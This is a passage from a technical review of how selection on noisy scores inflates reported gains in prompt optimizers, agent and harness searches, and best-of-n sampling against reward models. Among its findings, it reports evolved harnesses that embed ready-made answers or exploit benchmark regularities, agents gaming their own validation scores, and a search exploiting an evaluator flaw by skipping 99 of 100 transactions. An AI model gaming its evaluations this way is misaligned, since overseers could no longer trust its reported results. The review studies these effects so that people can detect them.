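| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 64 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 64 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
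| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's own score showed twice the real improvement on TREC and a large improvement on Banking77, where there was hardly any. On GSM8K the task model already scored about 95%, so there was little left to gain. The normal model correctly predicted that GEPA would overstate its gains, but with 16 items the overstatement was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount, probably because luck on the same validation items also determines which programs GEPA develops further.

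GEPA's real gains barely depended on the size of the validation set. A larger set uses more calls on each candidate, so 1,000 calls allowed only three candidates and three to five rewriting attempts with 256 items, compared with around 40 attempts with 16 items. The smaller set allowed more search but led to worse choices, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The discarded candidates show the same trade-off. On TREC, the best program that Hu and Tang checked scored 4.9 points higher than the one GEPA returned with 16 items, but only 0.2 points higher with 256. The search with 16 items had found a program about 24 points better than the starting one, compared with 19 for the search with 256, but GEPA returned a different program. Part of that advantage may be luck, because the highest score among twelve programs tested on 600 questions is also slightly inflated.

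Longer runs gave similar results. At 2,250 calls, GEPA had collected 91 programs when it used 16 validation items and nine when it used 256. The real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively, but the reported gain with 16 items had grown to 45.0 points.

MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection because it drafts its instructions before the search. The runs with 16 and 256 validation items chose from nearly identical lists of instructions, so they differed mainly in how accurately they scored each instruction. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain and did better with all five random seeds. With 16 items, six to nine instructions sometimes tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting instruction in three of ten runs. The larger set requires 16 times as many evaluations, and it gave no significant improvement on Banking77, where the instructions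 hardly differed in quality.

GEPA's published gains are not necessarily inflated in the same way, because *GEPA* (2025) reports scores on test sets separate from the training and validation data. The average gains over six benchmarks are 9.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 12.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The paper also notes that GEPA uses most of its budget on validation, and suggests smaller validation sets to save calls. Hu and Tang's results suggest that smaller sets might reduce real accuracy only slightly, but would make the validation score a much worse guide to progress.

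### Starting from a good prompt

Replacing "Classify the question." with a proper instruction is an easy improvement, and people who run an optimizer often start with a better prompt than that. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own one-sentence instruction, the first round produced roughly all of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from the final instruction of an earlier run, and restarted GEPA from one of its own best programs.

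| System and task | 16 items: reported gain | Real gain | 256 items: reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Almost all the progress reported with 16 items was luck, and real improvements had become rare. On TREC, only 5% of the loop's rewrites beat their incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% beat their incumbent, but only 5% did so by more than 2 points.

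The loop results combine four planned random seeds with four that Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results. They treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The added runs showed about the same overstatement as the planned ones.

An optimizer that starts from a strong prompt does not always report a false gain. In a pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA started from a hand-tuned prompt for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several documents. After 1,290 metric calls, it returned the starting prompt. SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice for the model, rejected all 20 of its proposed edits to the same prompt.

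### An audit on 64 fresh items

Hu and Tang then tested how accurately a loop reported its own gain. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the real gain averaged 6.2 points, and the reported gain was on average 10.8 points higher than that. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single report was 15.5 points.

Shrinking each accepted gain according to the reliability estimated from the loop's own records required no extra evaluations and removed nearly all of the average bias. But the bias in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, because all the rewrites share some of the incumbent's accumulated luck on the reused items. The method's typical error was 10.7 points, no better than that of testing the starting and final instructions on 16 fresh items.

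Testing the two instructions on 64 fresh items took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still almost as large as the average gain. With 128 fresh items, the error was 4.4 points. When the search had used 256 selection items, its own report was off by 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a test on 64 fresh items. A small fresh test is therefore useful mainly when the selection set was small, and measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred items.

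### Late additions and limits

Some of these analyses were not part of the original plan. Hu and Tang finished the script for the main study ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 had finished, and afterwards only fixed a bug that stopped it from saving its output. They cut GEPA's budget from 4,000 to 1,000 calls to save time. They added the comparison of reported and real gains after seeing eight GEPA runs, all with 256 validation items. In response to reviews, they later added the longer GEPA runs with 16 items, the MIPROv2 runs and the strong starts, each with a written plan.

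The comparison of individual accepted changes with the normal model was also not planned in advance. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the normal model predicted 9.0. These averages are close even though the model erred in both directions. For example, the overstatement was 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9 on TREC with the smaller language model, and 12.9 against 7.0 on Banking77.

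The study covers only instructions, on tasks where a program can mark the answers, and uses models of up to 27 billion parameters. It does not cover agents, code or scores from a model acting as judge.

### Larger models and other tasks

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. The study used GEPA to improve the prompts of a research agent built on GPT-5.4, which searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Other models judged the citations, and each report received a score between 0 and 1. GEPA chose among its candidates on 24 validation tasks, and a separate test used 500 tasks on other topics. In three runs, the validation gains were 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, while the test gains were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. On average, the test gain was about half the validation gain.

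Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small, noisy set. Answers copied from the training tasks seem a less likely cause, although they made up nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run. The new prompt gained only 0.090 even on the training questions whose answers it might contain, and the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, so copied answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

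The size of the gap is also plausible. The results on the 500 test tasks imply a standard error of about 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks. If the seven candidates in the first run had been equally good, picking the best would have added about 0.06 on average. The starting prompt also scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which made the gain look larger. Together these account for about three quarters of the 0.123 gap in that run, and chance could easily explain the rest.

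Scoring every report three times did not increase the real gain. One would expect this if most of the noise came from the choice of tasks, but each version had only two runs.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a smaller gap. GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on tasks ranging from legal questions to privacy. In 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of these runs, but test accuracy fell in three of those 12. Each run tried at most three revisions, which limits the inflation from selection. However, GPT-5 saw validation results after the first round, so the gap may include some direct overfitting.

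Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many answers changed between right and wrong, which determines how noisy a comparison of two prompts is. On a test of 49 questions about hearsay evidence, one revised prompt corrected seven answers and made six others wrong. Its net gain was 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. The same prompt had gained 20 points on 25 validation questions.

Single results can be far more extreme. In the main experiments of *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, one SkillOpt run on HotpotQA gained 15.6 points on its selection items and lost 3.2 on held-out questions. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimized by GEPA with 30 training examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The winner's curse probably does not fully explain such a large loss. GEPA keeps the starting prompt among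 its candidates, so a prompt that was truly 28 points worse could replace it only if chance shifted their selection scores by at least 28 points in the worse prompt's favor.

A small selection set can also hide a real difference between prompts without inflating their scores. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether sources support a claim each got 16 of 24 development questions right. On 120 held-out questions, their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points.

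## Measurements in program and agent search

Prompt optimizers nearly always score candidates on a sample of questions, but program search uses more varied measurements. Some programs produce an object that a computer can check exactly, while others have to be scored with a simulation, a training run or an agent's attempt at a task. The scoring method determines how much of a winning score can be luck.

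### Three kinds of evaluator

When an evaluator measures one fixed mathematical object exactly, chance cannot inflate the score. This applies to FunSearch's cap sets and to AlphaEvolve's schemes for multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications. The programs that look for the matrix schemes start from random numbers, so they may succeed on one run and fail on the next, but anyone can check algebraically whether a finished scheme works.

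Other evaluators give the same score every time but cover only a sample of problems. FunSearch scored its bin-packing rules this way, and DeepMind scored AlphaEvolve's rules for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres on simulations of past workloads. Rerunning such an evaluator doesn't show how much of a score came from a lucky choice of problems, because the problems are the same each time. Li's bin-packing searches showed that this luck can have a large effect when each score covers only a few problems.

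In the third class, the score also varies from run to run. AlphaEvolve's work on low-level code for training models is an example, because the score is a measured running time. Searches over training recipes and agents are usually in this class too.

| Evaluator | Examples | Source of luck in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score of one fixed object | Cap sets, matrix multiplication | None |
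| Repeatable score on a sample of problems | Bin packing, data-centre scheduling | Choice of problems |
| Score that varies between runs | Running times, model training, agent tasks | Individual runs, and usually the choice of problems |

Setting a language model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, does not make its scores repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same 200 maths problems twice at temperature zero. With 64 requests running at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between right and wrong, compared with four when requests ran one at a time. Most of the variation came from the server processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the model's calculations.

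### Agents that enter machine-learning contests

MLE-bench is a benchmark built from past Kaggle contests. An agent writes programs that train models on the contest data, and it wins a medal if its final submission would have placed high enough on the contest's leaderboard. The agent cannot see the test scores, so it has to choose its submission by validation scores computed on part of the training data.

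Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much choosing final programs by validation score lowers the medal rate on the benchmark's easier contests. They let four agents search with validation scores as usual, then picked each final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. The best agent's rate was 47.7% when validation scores determined the final program.

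They also let the agents use test scores throughout the search. For two agents, this was no better than using test scores only for the final choice. For the other two, which always built on the current top scorer, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the improvement. Noise in the validation scores therefore hurt the results mainly at the final choice, when the agent had often already written a better program than the one it submitted.

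The 9 to 13 points probably overestimate selection regret, because choosing a program by its test score also selects for luck on the test set. No selection rule without access to the test scores could be expected to recover the full amount.

Longer searches made the problem worse. In 90-hour runs, one agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours, and another's peaked at about 53% before declining. Both agents' validation results kept improving while their medal rates fell, a pattern Toledo and colleagues called overfitting.

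*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, disputes that diagnosis. In the earlier systems, agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a mediocre program could win because it had an easy split. *AIRA2* used the same splits throughout the search. Agents trained their models on 80% of the labelled data, the search compared programs on another 10%, and the final choice used the last 10%. A separate process calculated the scores, and the agents never saw the labels for either 10%.

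The table shows the average leaderboard percentile over 30 contests, where higher is better.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden splits | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 and 18.4 points. With fixed splits, the final choice was about 4 points below the candidate with the highest test score.

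Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline, and that agents had not memorised the validation data. Their main evidence is that test performance kept rising even when they made the final choice on the same 10% that had guided the search. Making that choice on the untouched 10% instead made only a marginal difference. This is good evidence against harmful overfitting within 72 hours, but the search scores may still have been too high, because scores can become more inflated even as true quality improves.

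The evidence that noise caused the earlier decline is weaker, because the new protocol changed several things at once. It removed lucky splits, but it also prevented agents from gaming their own scores and removed bugs in their evaluation code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, after which the search could not progress.

### Evolved code-writing pipelines

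In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) evolved pipelines in which one small language model writes a program, a computer runs it, and a model tries to repair any errors. The search kept a population of 20 pipelines. In each generation, it ran every pipeline once on 25 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises. McAndrews later ran the main configurations five times on all 164 problems and compared the averages with earlier single runs.

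| Configuration | Solved in a single run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no repair | 82 | 76.6 |
| Same model writes and repairs | 99 | 94.0 |
| Different models write and repair | 101 | 93.6 |
| Best evolved pipeline | 106 | 98.2 |

McAndrews summarises these drops as 5 to 7% inflation and attributes them to the search, which evaluates each pipeline once and so favours lucky ones. The percentages are relative; in absolute terms the drops are 3 to 5 percentage points. Selection by the search cannot explain all of them, because the model without repair dropped by a similar proportion and no search had selected it. An unselected single run should be too low as often as it is too high, but all four single runs were too high by 1.5 to 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs, which would be very unlikely by chance. Either the single runs were themselves chosen as the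 better ones of several, or something else changed before the five-run tests.

The search scores show a much larger gap. The winner of one search solved 22 of its 25 problems (88%) but averaged 57% on the full set. Another search's winner solved 21 of 25 (84%) and averaged 60%. If 20 pipelines were equally good and had independent noise, choosing the best score on 25 problems would inflate the winner's score by about 18 points, and choosing across generations would inflate it more. Easy samples may explain some of the rest, because the 25 problems changed from one generation to the next.

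The best pipeline in the five-run tests came from the search whose winner had solved 21 problems, so the search with the higher top score produced a worse winner. This reversal is weak evidence on its own, because the top scores differed by one problem and the searches used different samples, only one of which McAndrews had balanced for difficulty.

### Searches over agent harnesses

A harness is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. Meta-Harness searches over this code by having a model write a new harness in each round. According to *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), Meta-Harness scores each harness on the full set of validation tasks and finally returns the one with the highest recorded average.

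In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a search does better than attempting each task several times. They used a similar system on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and allowed every method five rounds or attempts. Averaged over three models, the starting harness solved 67.6% of tasks and the evolved one 69.7%. Five attempts with the starting harness solved 82.0% when the tasks' own tests were used to pick out a successful attempt. Evolution solved 79.0% when a task counted as solved if any of the search's five attempts at it succeeded.

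Repeated attempts can therefore explain much of a harness's apparent improvement. The experiment does not separate luck in choosing a harness from fitting the harness to particular tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that the evolved harnesses generalised only modestly to held-out tasks. Evolution did better on long games, where adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

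*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 89% of the average gain from harness evolution to overfitting, but much of this overfitting is not due to luck. Some evolved harnesses contain ready-made solutions or exploit regularities in how the benchmark constructs its questions, and the most extreme ones no longer call the language model. The same regularities can occur in the search, validation and test questions, so a harness that exploits them also scores higher on held-out items. Choosing the harness on a separate validation set improved held-out results in some of the 16 settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

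A validation set also becomes less independent when its results guide later edits. After each round, the optimizer in *VERSE* (2026) receives its validation accuracy and a list of the validation tasks that its latest edit fixed or broke, including whether each change held on a rerun, but not the tasks themselves. *VERSE* acknowledges that validation accuracy can still overstate test accuracy, and it uses the theory of adaptive reuse to bound the gap in terms of how much the feedback reveals.

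### One search loop in two search spaces

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between luck and real progress. The study used a language model to improve programs that rank hotels for travel searches. Its main score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when hotels that users clicked or booked appear near the top. Patel and Patel rescored the winning programs on about 60,000 held-out searches.

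In the first campaign, the model could change only the formula that guides the training of the ranking program. Scores on the selection set rose steadily, but the final winners gained only 0.0004 to 0.0014 on held-out data. The best one beat its own starting program by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.76). A random search with the same budget did as well or better.

The selection set was too small to measure the differences between programs reliably. Removing one component of a program usually changed its score by less than 0.005, while the score's 95% margin of error was 0.007 to 0.009. Increasing the selection set from 1,600 to 6,000 searches halved the noise and tripled the gain on held-out data. Adding expert knowledge to the prompt made the search faster but didn't improve the held-out result.

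In the second campaign, the model could also create new input features and combine several ranking models. The table shows the gains of three runs over the starting program.

| Run | Gain on selection set | Gain on held-out searches | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0138 | 0.0094 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.0141 | 0.0100 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.0180 | 0.0130 | 72% |

Patel and Patel tuned the settings of a conventional ranking program in 40 trials, and the tuned program kept 66% of its lead over the same starting program. So ordinary tuning lost about the same share of its apparent gain as the language model's search did, although all three evolved programs beat the tuned one on held-out data.

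The normal model predicts this contrast, because the real differences were small compared with the noise in the first campaign and larger in the second. Patel and Patel say the campaigns differed only in the search space, but the second campaign's prompt also mentioned two kinds of features they had already found useful.

They had found these features by building one candidate by hand before running the second search. Under their rule, a search is worth running only if such a candidate's gain is at least 2.5 times the "noise floor". The hand-built candidate gained 0.013, which is less than twice the margin of error above, so the noise floor must be smaller than that margin for the candidate to pass. The check also depends on who builds the candidate, because a search space may contain good programs that nobody has thought of.

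### Apparent learning in an unchanged model

A before-and-after comparison can produce a similar illusion without any search among programs. Xu and colleagues studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. One common measure of progress takes the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and counts how many the trained model solves at least once.

When Xu and colleagues put an unchanged model through the same procedure, it appeared to have learned 7 of 25 such problems from a difficult maths contest. Some problems were on the list only because the model had been unlucky in its first 128 attempts, so a second set of attempts was likely to solve a few of them. In repeated comparisons, the unchanged model scored between 0 and 36%. Two self-training methods scored within that range, at 17 to 36%. Training on answers from a stronger model scored 55 to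 67%, clearly above it.

When the measure required two correct answers instead of one, the unchanged model still scored an average of 5.8% across 110 comparisons with itself. Its score had fallen to zero in a single comparison, which made the stricter measure seem to solve the problem.

### Publishing the best of several runs

Running a whole search several times and publishing the best result adds another layer of selection. Suppose each run keeps the highest-scoring of 100 equally good prompts, and the authors publish the top scorer from ten runs. That prompt is the highest-scoring of 1,000. On the 200-question test with independent noise, its selection score is inflated by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 8.1 for a single run.

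Choosing the best run by its held-out score still produces a winner's curse, because the held-out set is then used for selection. If ten final prompts each had a true accuracy of 70% and were scored on 600 held-out questions, the best score would be up to 2.9 points too high on average. A reader who knows only that the score came from held-out data cannot correct for this.

Selecting the best of several runs can mislead even when a program's score is exact, because a method's best run is a poor guide to its typical one. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data between computers cheaply, the evaluator always gives the same program the same score. The table gives the results in thousandths, and higher is better.

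| Strategy | Average run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX found the best program, and its score on this task is genuine. But someone who runs EvoX once should expect the worst result of the three methods. A paper that reports only the best run would therefore recommend EvoX to readers who can do only one run and would be better off with AdaEvolve.

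Each strategy had only 40 runs, so its best-of-40 score comes from one exceptional run, and another 40 might produce a different ranking. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of run counts and run lengths, which researchers can calculate from the logs they already have.

### A test that separates luck from other causes

When a winner does worse after the search, rescoring it in steps can separate some of the causes, which a single new score cannot do. The starting candidate should go through the same steps, so that a harder set of items is not mistaken for a loss of quality. The last column gives an invented example of a winner's lead over the starting candidate.

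| Scored on | What a smaller lead suggests | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original selection run | | 12 |
| Same items, new random seeds | Lucky runs | 9 |
| New items from the same distribution | Lucky items, or fitting to the selection items | 4 |
| Items from a different distribution | Gains that depend on the original kind of task | 3 |

New seeds help only if scores vary between runs. Each item then needs several new runs, because one rerun has noise of its own.

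If the lead shrinks on new items, the formula for average inflation can roughly estimate how much of the drop could be luck. The estimate can be too low when a loop reuses its items, as Hu and Tang found with GEPA. A drop several times larger than predicted would be better evidence of memorisation, especially if the proposer had seen the selection items and their answers.

If the lead shrinks only on a different distribution, luck is an unlikely explanation. The harnesses in *Harness-Delta Attribution* that exploited regularities in their benchmark could pass a test on new items from that benchmark and fail on questions constructed differently. Other changes in conditions can also shrink a lead. One of Patel and Patel's evolved programs beat the tuned baseline on held-out searches, but when they trained both on the full dataset, the program scored 0.4490 and a retuned baseline scored 0.4544.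 After they gave the program settings suited to the larger dataset and dropped one of its three models, it scored 0.4619.

All three steps can miss a flaw in the evaluator. One of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all 100 appeared. In two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, the search found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The best score was 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

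AdaEvolve also had the highest average on this task, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is lower than the average for either of the other two systems. New seeds and new workloads would not have exposed the trick, because skipping transactions saves time on any workload. Someone had to read the program or check its output for missing transactions.

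## The parallel with best-of-n selection against a reward model

Best-of-n sampling applies the same kind of selection to each answer a language model gives. The model writes n outputs for one prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its rating is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the gold reward, the score that represents what people really want.

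The parts correspond closely to those of a prompt or program search.

| Prompt or program search | Best-of-n |
|---|---|
| N candidates | n outputs for one prompt |
| Selection score | Proxy reward |
| True quality | Gold reward |
| Noise from the sampled items and runs | The reward model's error about that output |

The parallel is weakest in the last row, because a reward model's error doesn't come from the random draw of test items. The two kinds of selection still share much of their mathematics, and best-of-n experiments have measured the gold reward with far more candidates than any prompt search has used.

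### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

Researchers usually plot rewards against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of distance from the original model, instead of against n, so that they can compare best-of-n with methods that retrain the model. The KL divergence, in nats, is the average natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each output that best-of-n returns.

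The calculation is short if no two outputs tie. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and give each one a percentile u between 0 and 1, so that the percentile of a random output is uniformly distributed. The highest of n percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), so selection makes an output at percentile u more likely by that factor. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, and therefore

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

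This gives 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the chance of the better output, so the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

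The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 1,000, the error will be below 0.01 nats if every output has a probability below one in 200 million. Long written answers will often meet that condition, but multiple-choice answers cannot.

If proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the distance also limits the average gain in reward, which is at most σ√(2K) for any method at a distance of K nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a short proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). Best-of-n gains σ·e_n, where e_n is again the expected maximum, and this is between 91% and 96% of the limit for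 every n from 2 to 60,000. Its proxy reward therefore grows almost in proportion to the square root of the distance. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n eventually gains as much reward as the best possible method at the same distance.

This is the same slow growth as in prompt search, since KL is close to ln n − 1 once n is large. The win rate on the proxy also levels off. Beirami and colleagues show that the winner beats a single fresh output on the proxy with probability at most n/(n + 1), and this bound is already 94% at n = 16.

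### A gold reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on this kind of selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are too expensive to collect for thousands of outputs per prompt, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers by which one scored higher, then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n against each proxy and scored the winners with the gold model.

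As n increased, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d(α − βd),

measured from the average output of the original model. The coefficient α is the slope at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

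The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. Because d grows slowly with n, the curve is very flat when plotted against the number of samples. If the peak were at n = 100, five or six samples would already give about three quarters of the peak gain, and the gain would not return to zero until about five million samples. Stopping too early therefore loses little of the gain and saves most of the computation.

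One question from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how the gold score can decline as samples are added. With ten samples, the proxy's top choice was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred samples, it was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however. With 30,000 samples, the top choice was an answer about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

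Larger proxies did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced the decline, but the coefficients followed no simple law as data increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

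Making the answering model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same for both models.

Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to earn a higher proxy reward. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but along a different curve, d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original model for the same gain, so KL distance is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimized. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy reward.

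The gold reward in this experiment is the output of a model with the same architecture as the proxy, so the two models' errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### Why the gold reward falls

In the normal selection model, the real lead is a fixed share of the measured lead, so a wider search never makes the winner worse on average. Gao and colleagues prove the same identity for rewards. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal error, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy, with a slope equal to the reliability.

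David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this effect regressional Goodhart in their 2018 classification of the ways a measure fails once it becomes a target. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, so the gold reward falls short of the proxy. Extremal Goodhart, another of their categories, covers cases where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme values. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower initial slope of the gold reward mainly to the regressional effect and its eventual decline mainly to the extremal one.

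Independence between the error and quality guarantees only that the winner is, on average, at least as good as a random output, whatever the shape of the error. This is because an output with a higher gold reward is at least as likely to win as one with a lower gold reward. The fitted curve of Gao and colleagues eventually drops below the average for a random output, so if the formula held that far, the error could not be independent of quality.

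To guarantee that the gold reward never declines as n grows, the error must also have a regular shape. A log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, is sufficient. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all meet this condition. The most a larger n can then do is slow the gains in gold reward.

Without that condition, even a bounded independent error can cause a temporary decline in the winner's gold reward as the number of samples grows. Suppose gold rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model mistakenly adds 10 points to a random 1% of outputs. With 25 samples, the winner's gold reward averages 1.5, because usually no output has the bonus. With 200 samples, at least one output usually has the bonus and wins even if it is mediocre, so the average falls to 0.8. With 1,000 samples, about ten outputs have the bonus and the best of them wins,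 so the average returns to 1.5.

Error that depends on quality can do more lasting damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. Gold rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. A very high proxy reward then nearly always belongs to an ordinary output with a large error, because outputs that are actually that good are rarer.

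In this example, the average gold reward falls from about 0.9 among outputs with a proxy reward of 2 to about 0.3 among those with a proxy reward of 4. The limit at extreme proxy rewards is 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the winner increasingly comes from the upper edge of the ordinary range. They are still right that the gold reward stays bounded, whereas independent normal error would let it grow without limit.

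### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors offer another route to a decline. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that selecting outputs above an ever higher proxy threshold eventually brings the average gold reward back to that of a random output, under four conditions:

- The error is independent of the gold reward.
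- The gold reward has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stricter version of heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- The gold reward's upper tail is thinner than the error's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold.

The proxy reward is the sum of an output's true quality and an error, and an extreme sum most likely comes from one extreme part. If the error has the heavier tail, a huge proxy reward almost always means a huge error and an ordinary output. The same happens in best-of-n, because increasing n moves the winner towards higher proxy rewards.

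The borderline case is an error whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. Li studied best-of-n with Gumbel noise, which has such a tail, and found that as n grows, the winner's true quality levels off while its recorded score keeps rising. If quality is normal and the Gumbel noise has the same standard deviation, the winner's average quality is at most 1.28 standard deviations above the mean for any n. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, it would be 2.3 standard deviations above the mean at n = 1,000 and would keep rising without limit.

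For normally distributed gold rewards and independent error, the outcomes are as follows.

| Upper tail of the error | Example | Winner's average gold reward at very large n |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner than exponential | Normal | Keeps growing |
| Exponential | Gumbel | Levels off |
| Heavier than exponential | Power law | Returns to that of a random output |

Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard. Developers who train a model against a reward usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model, hoping to limit how much it exploits the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some models earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

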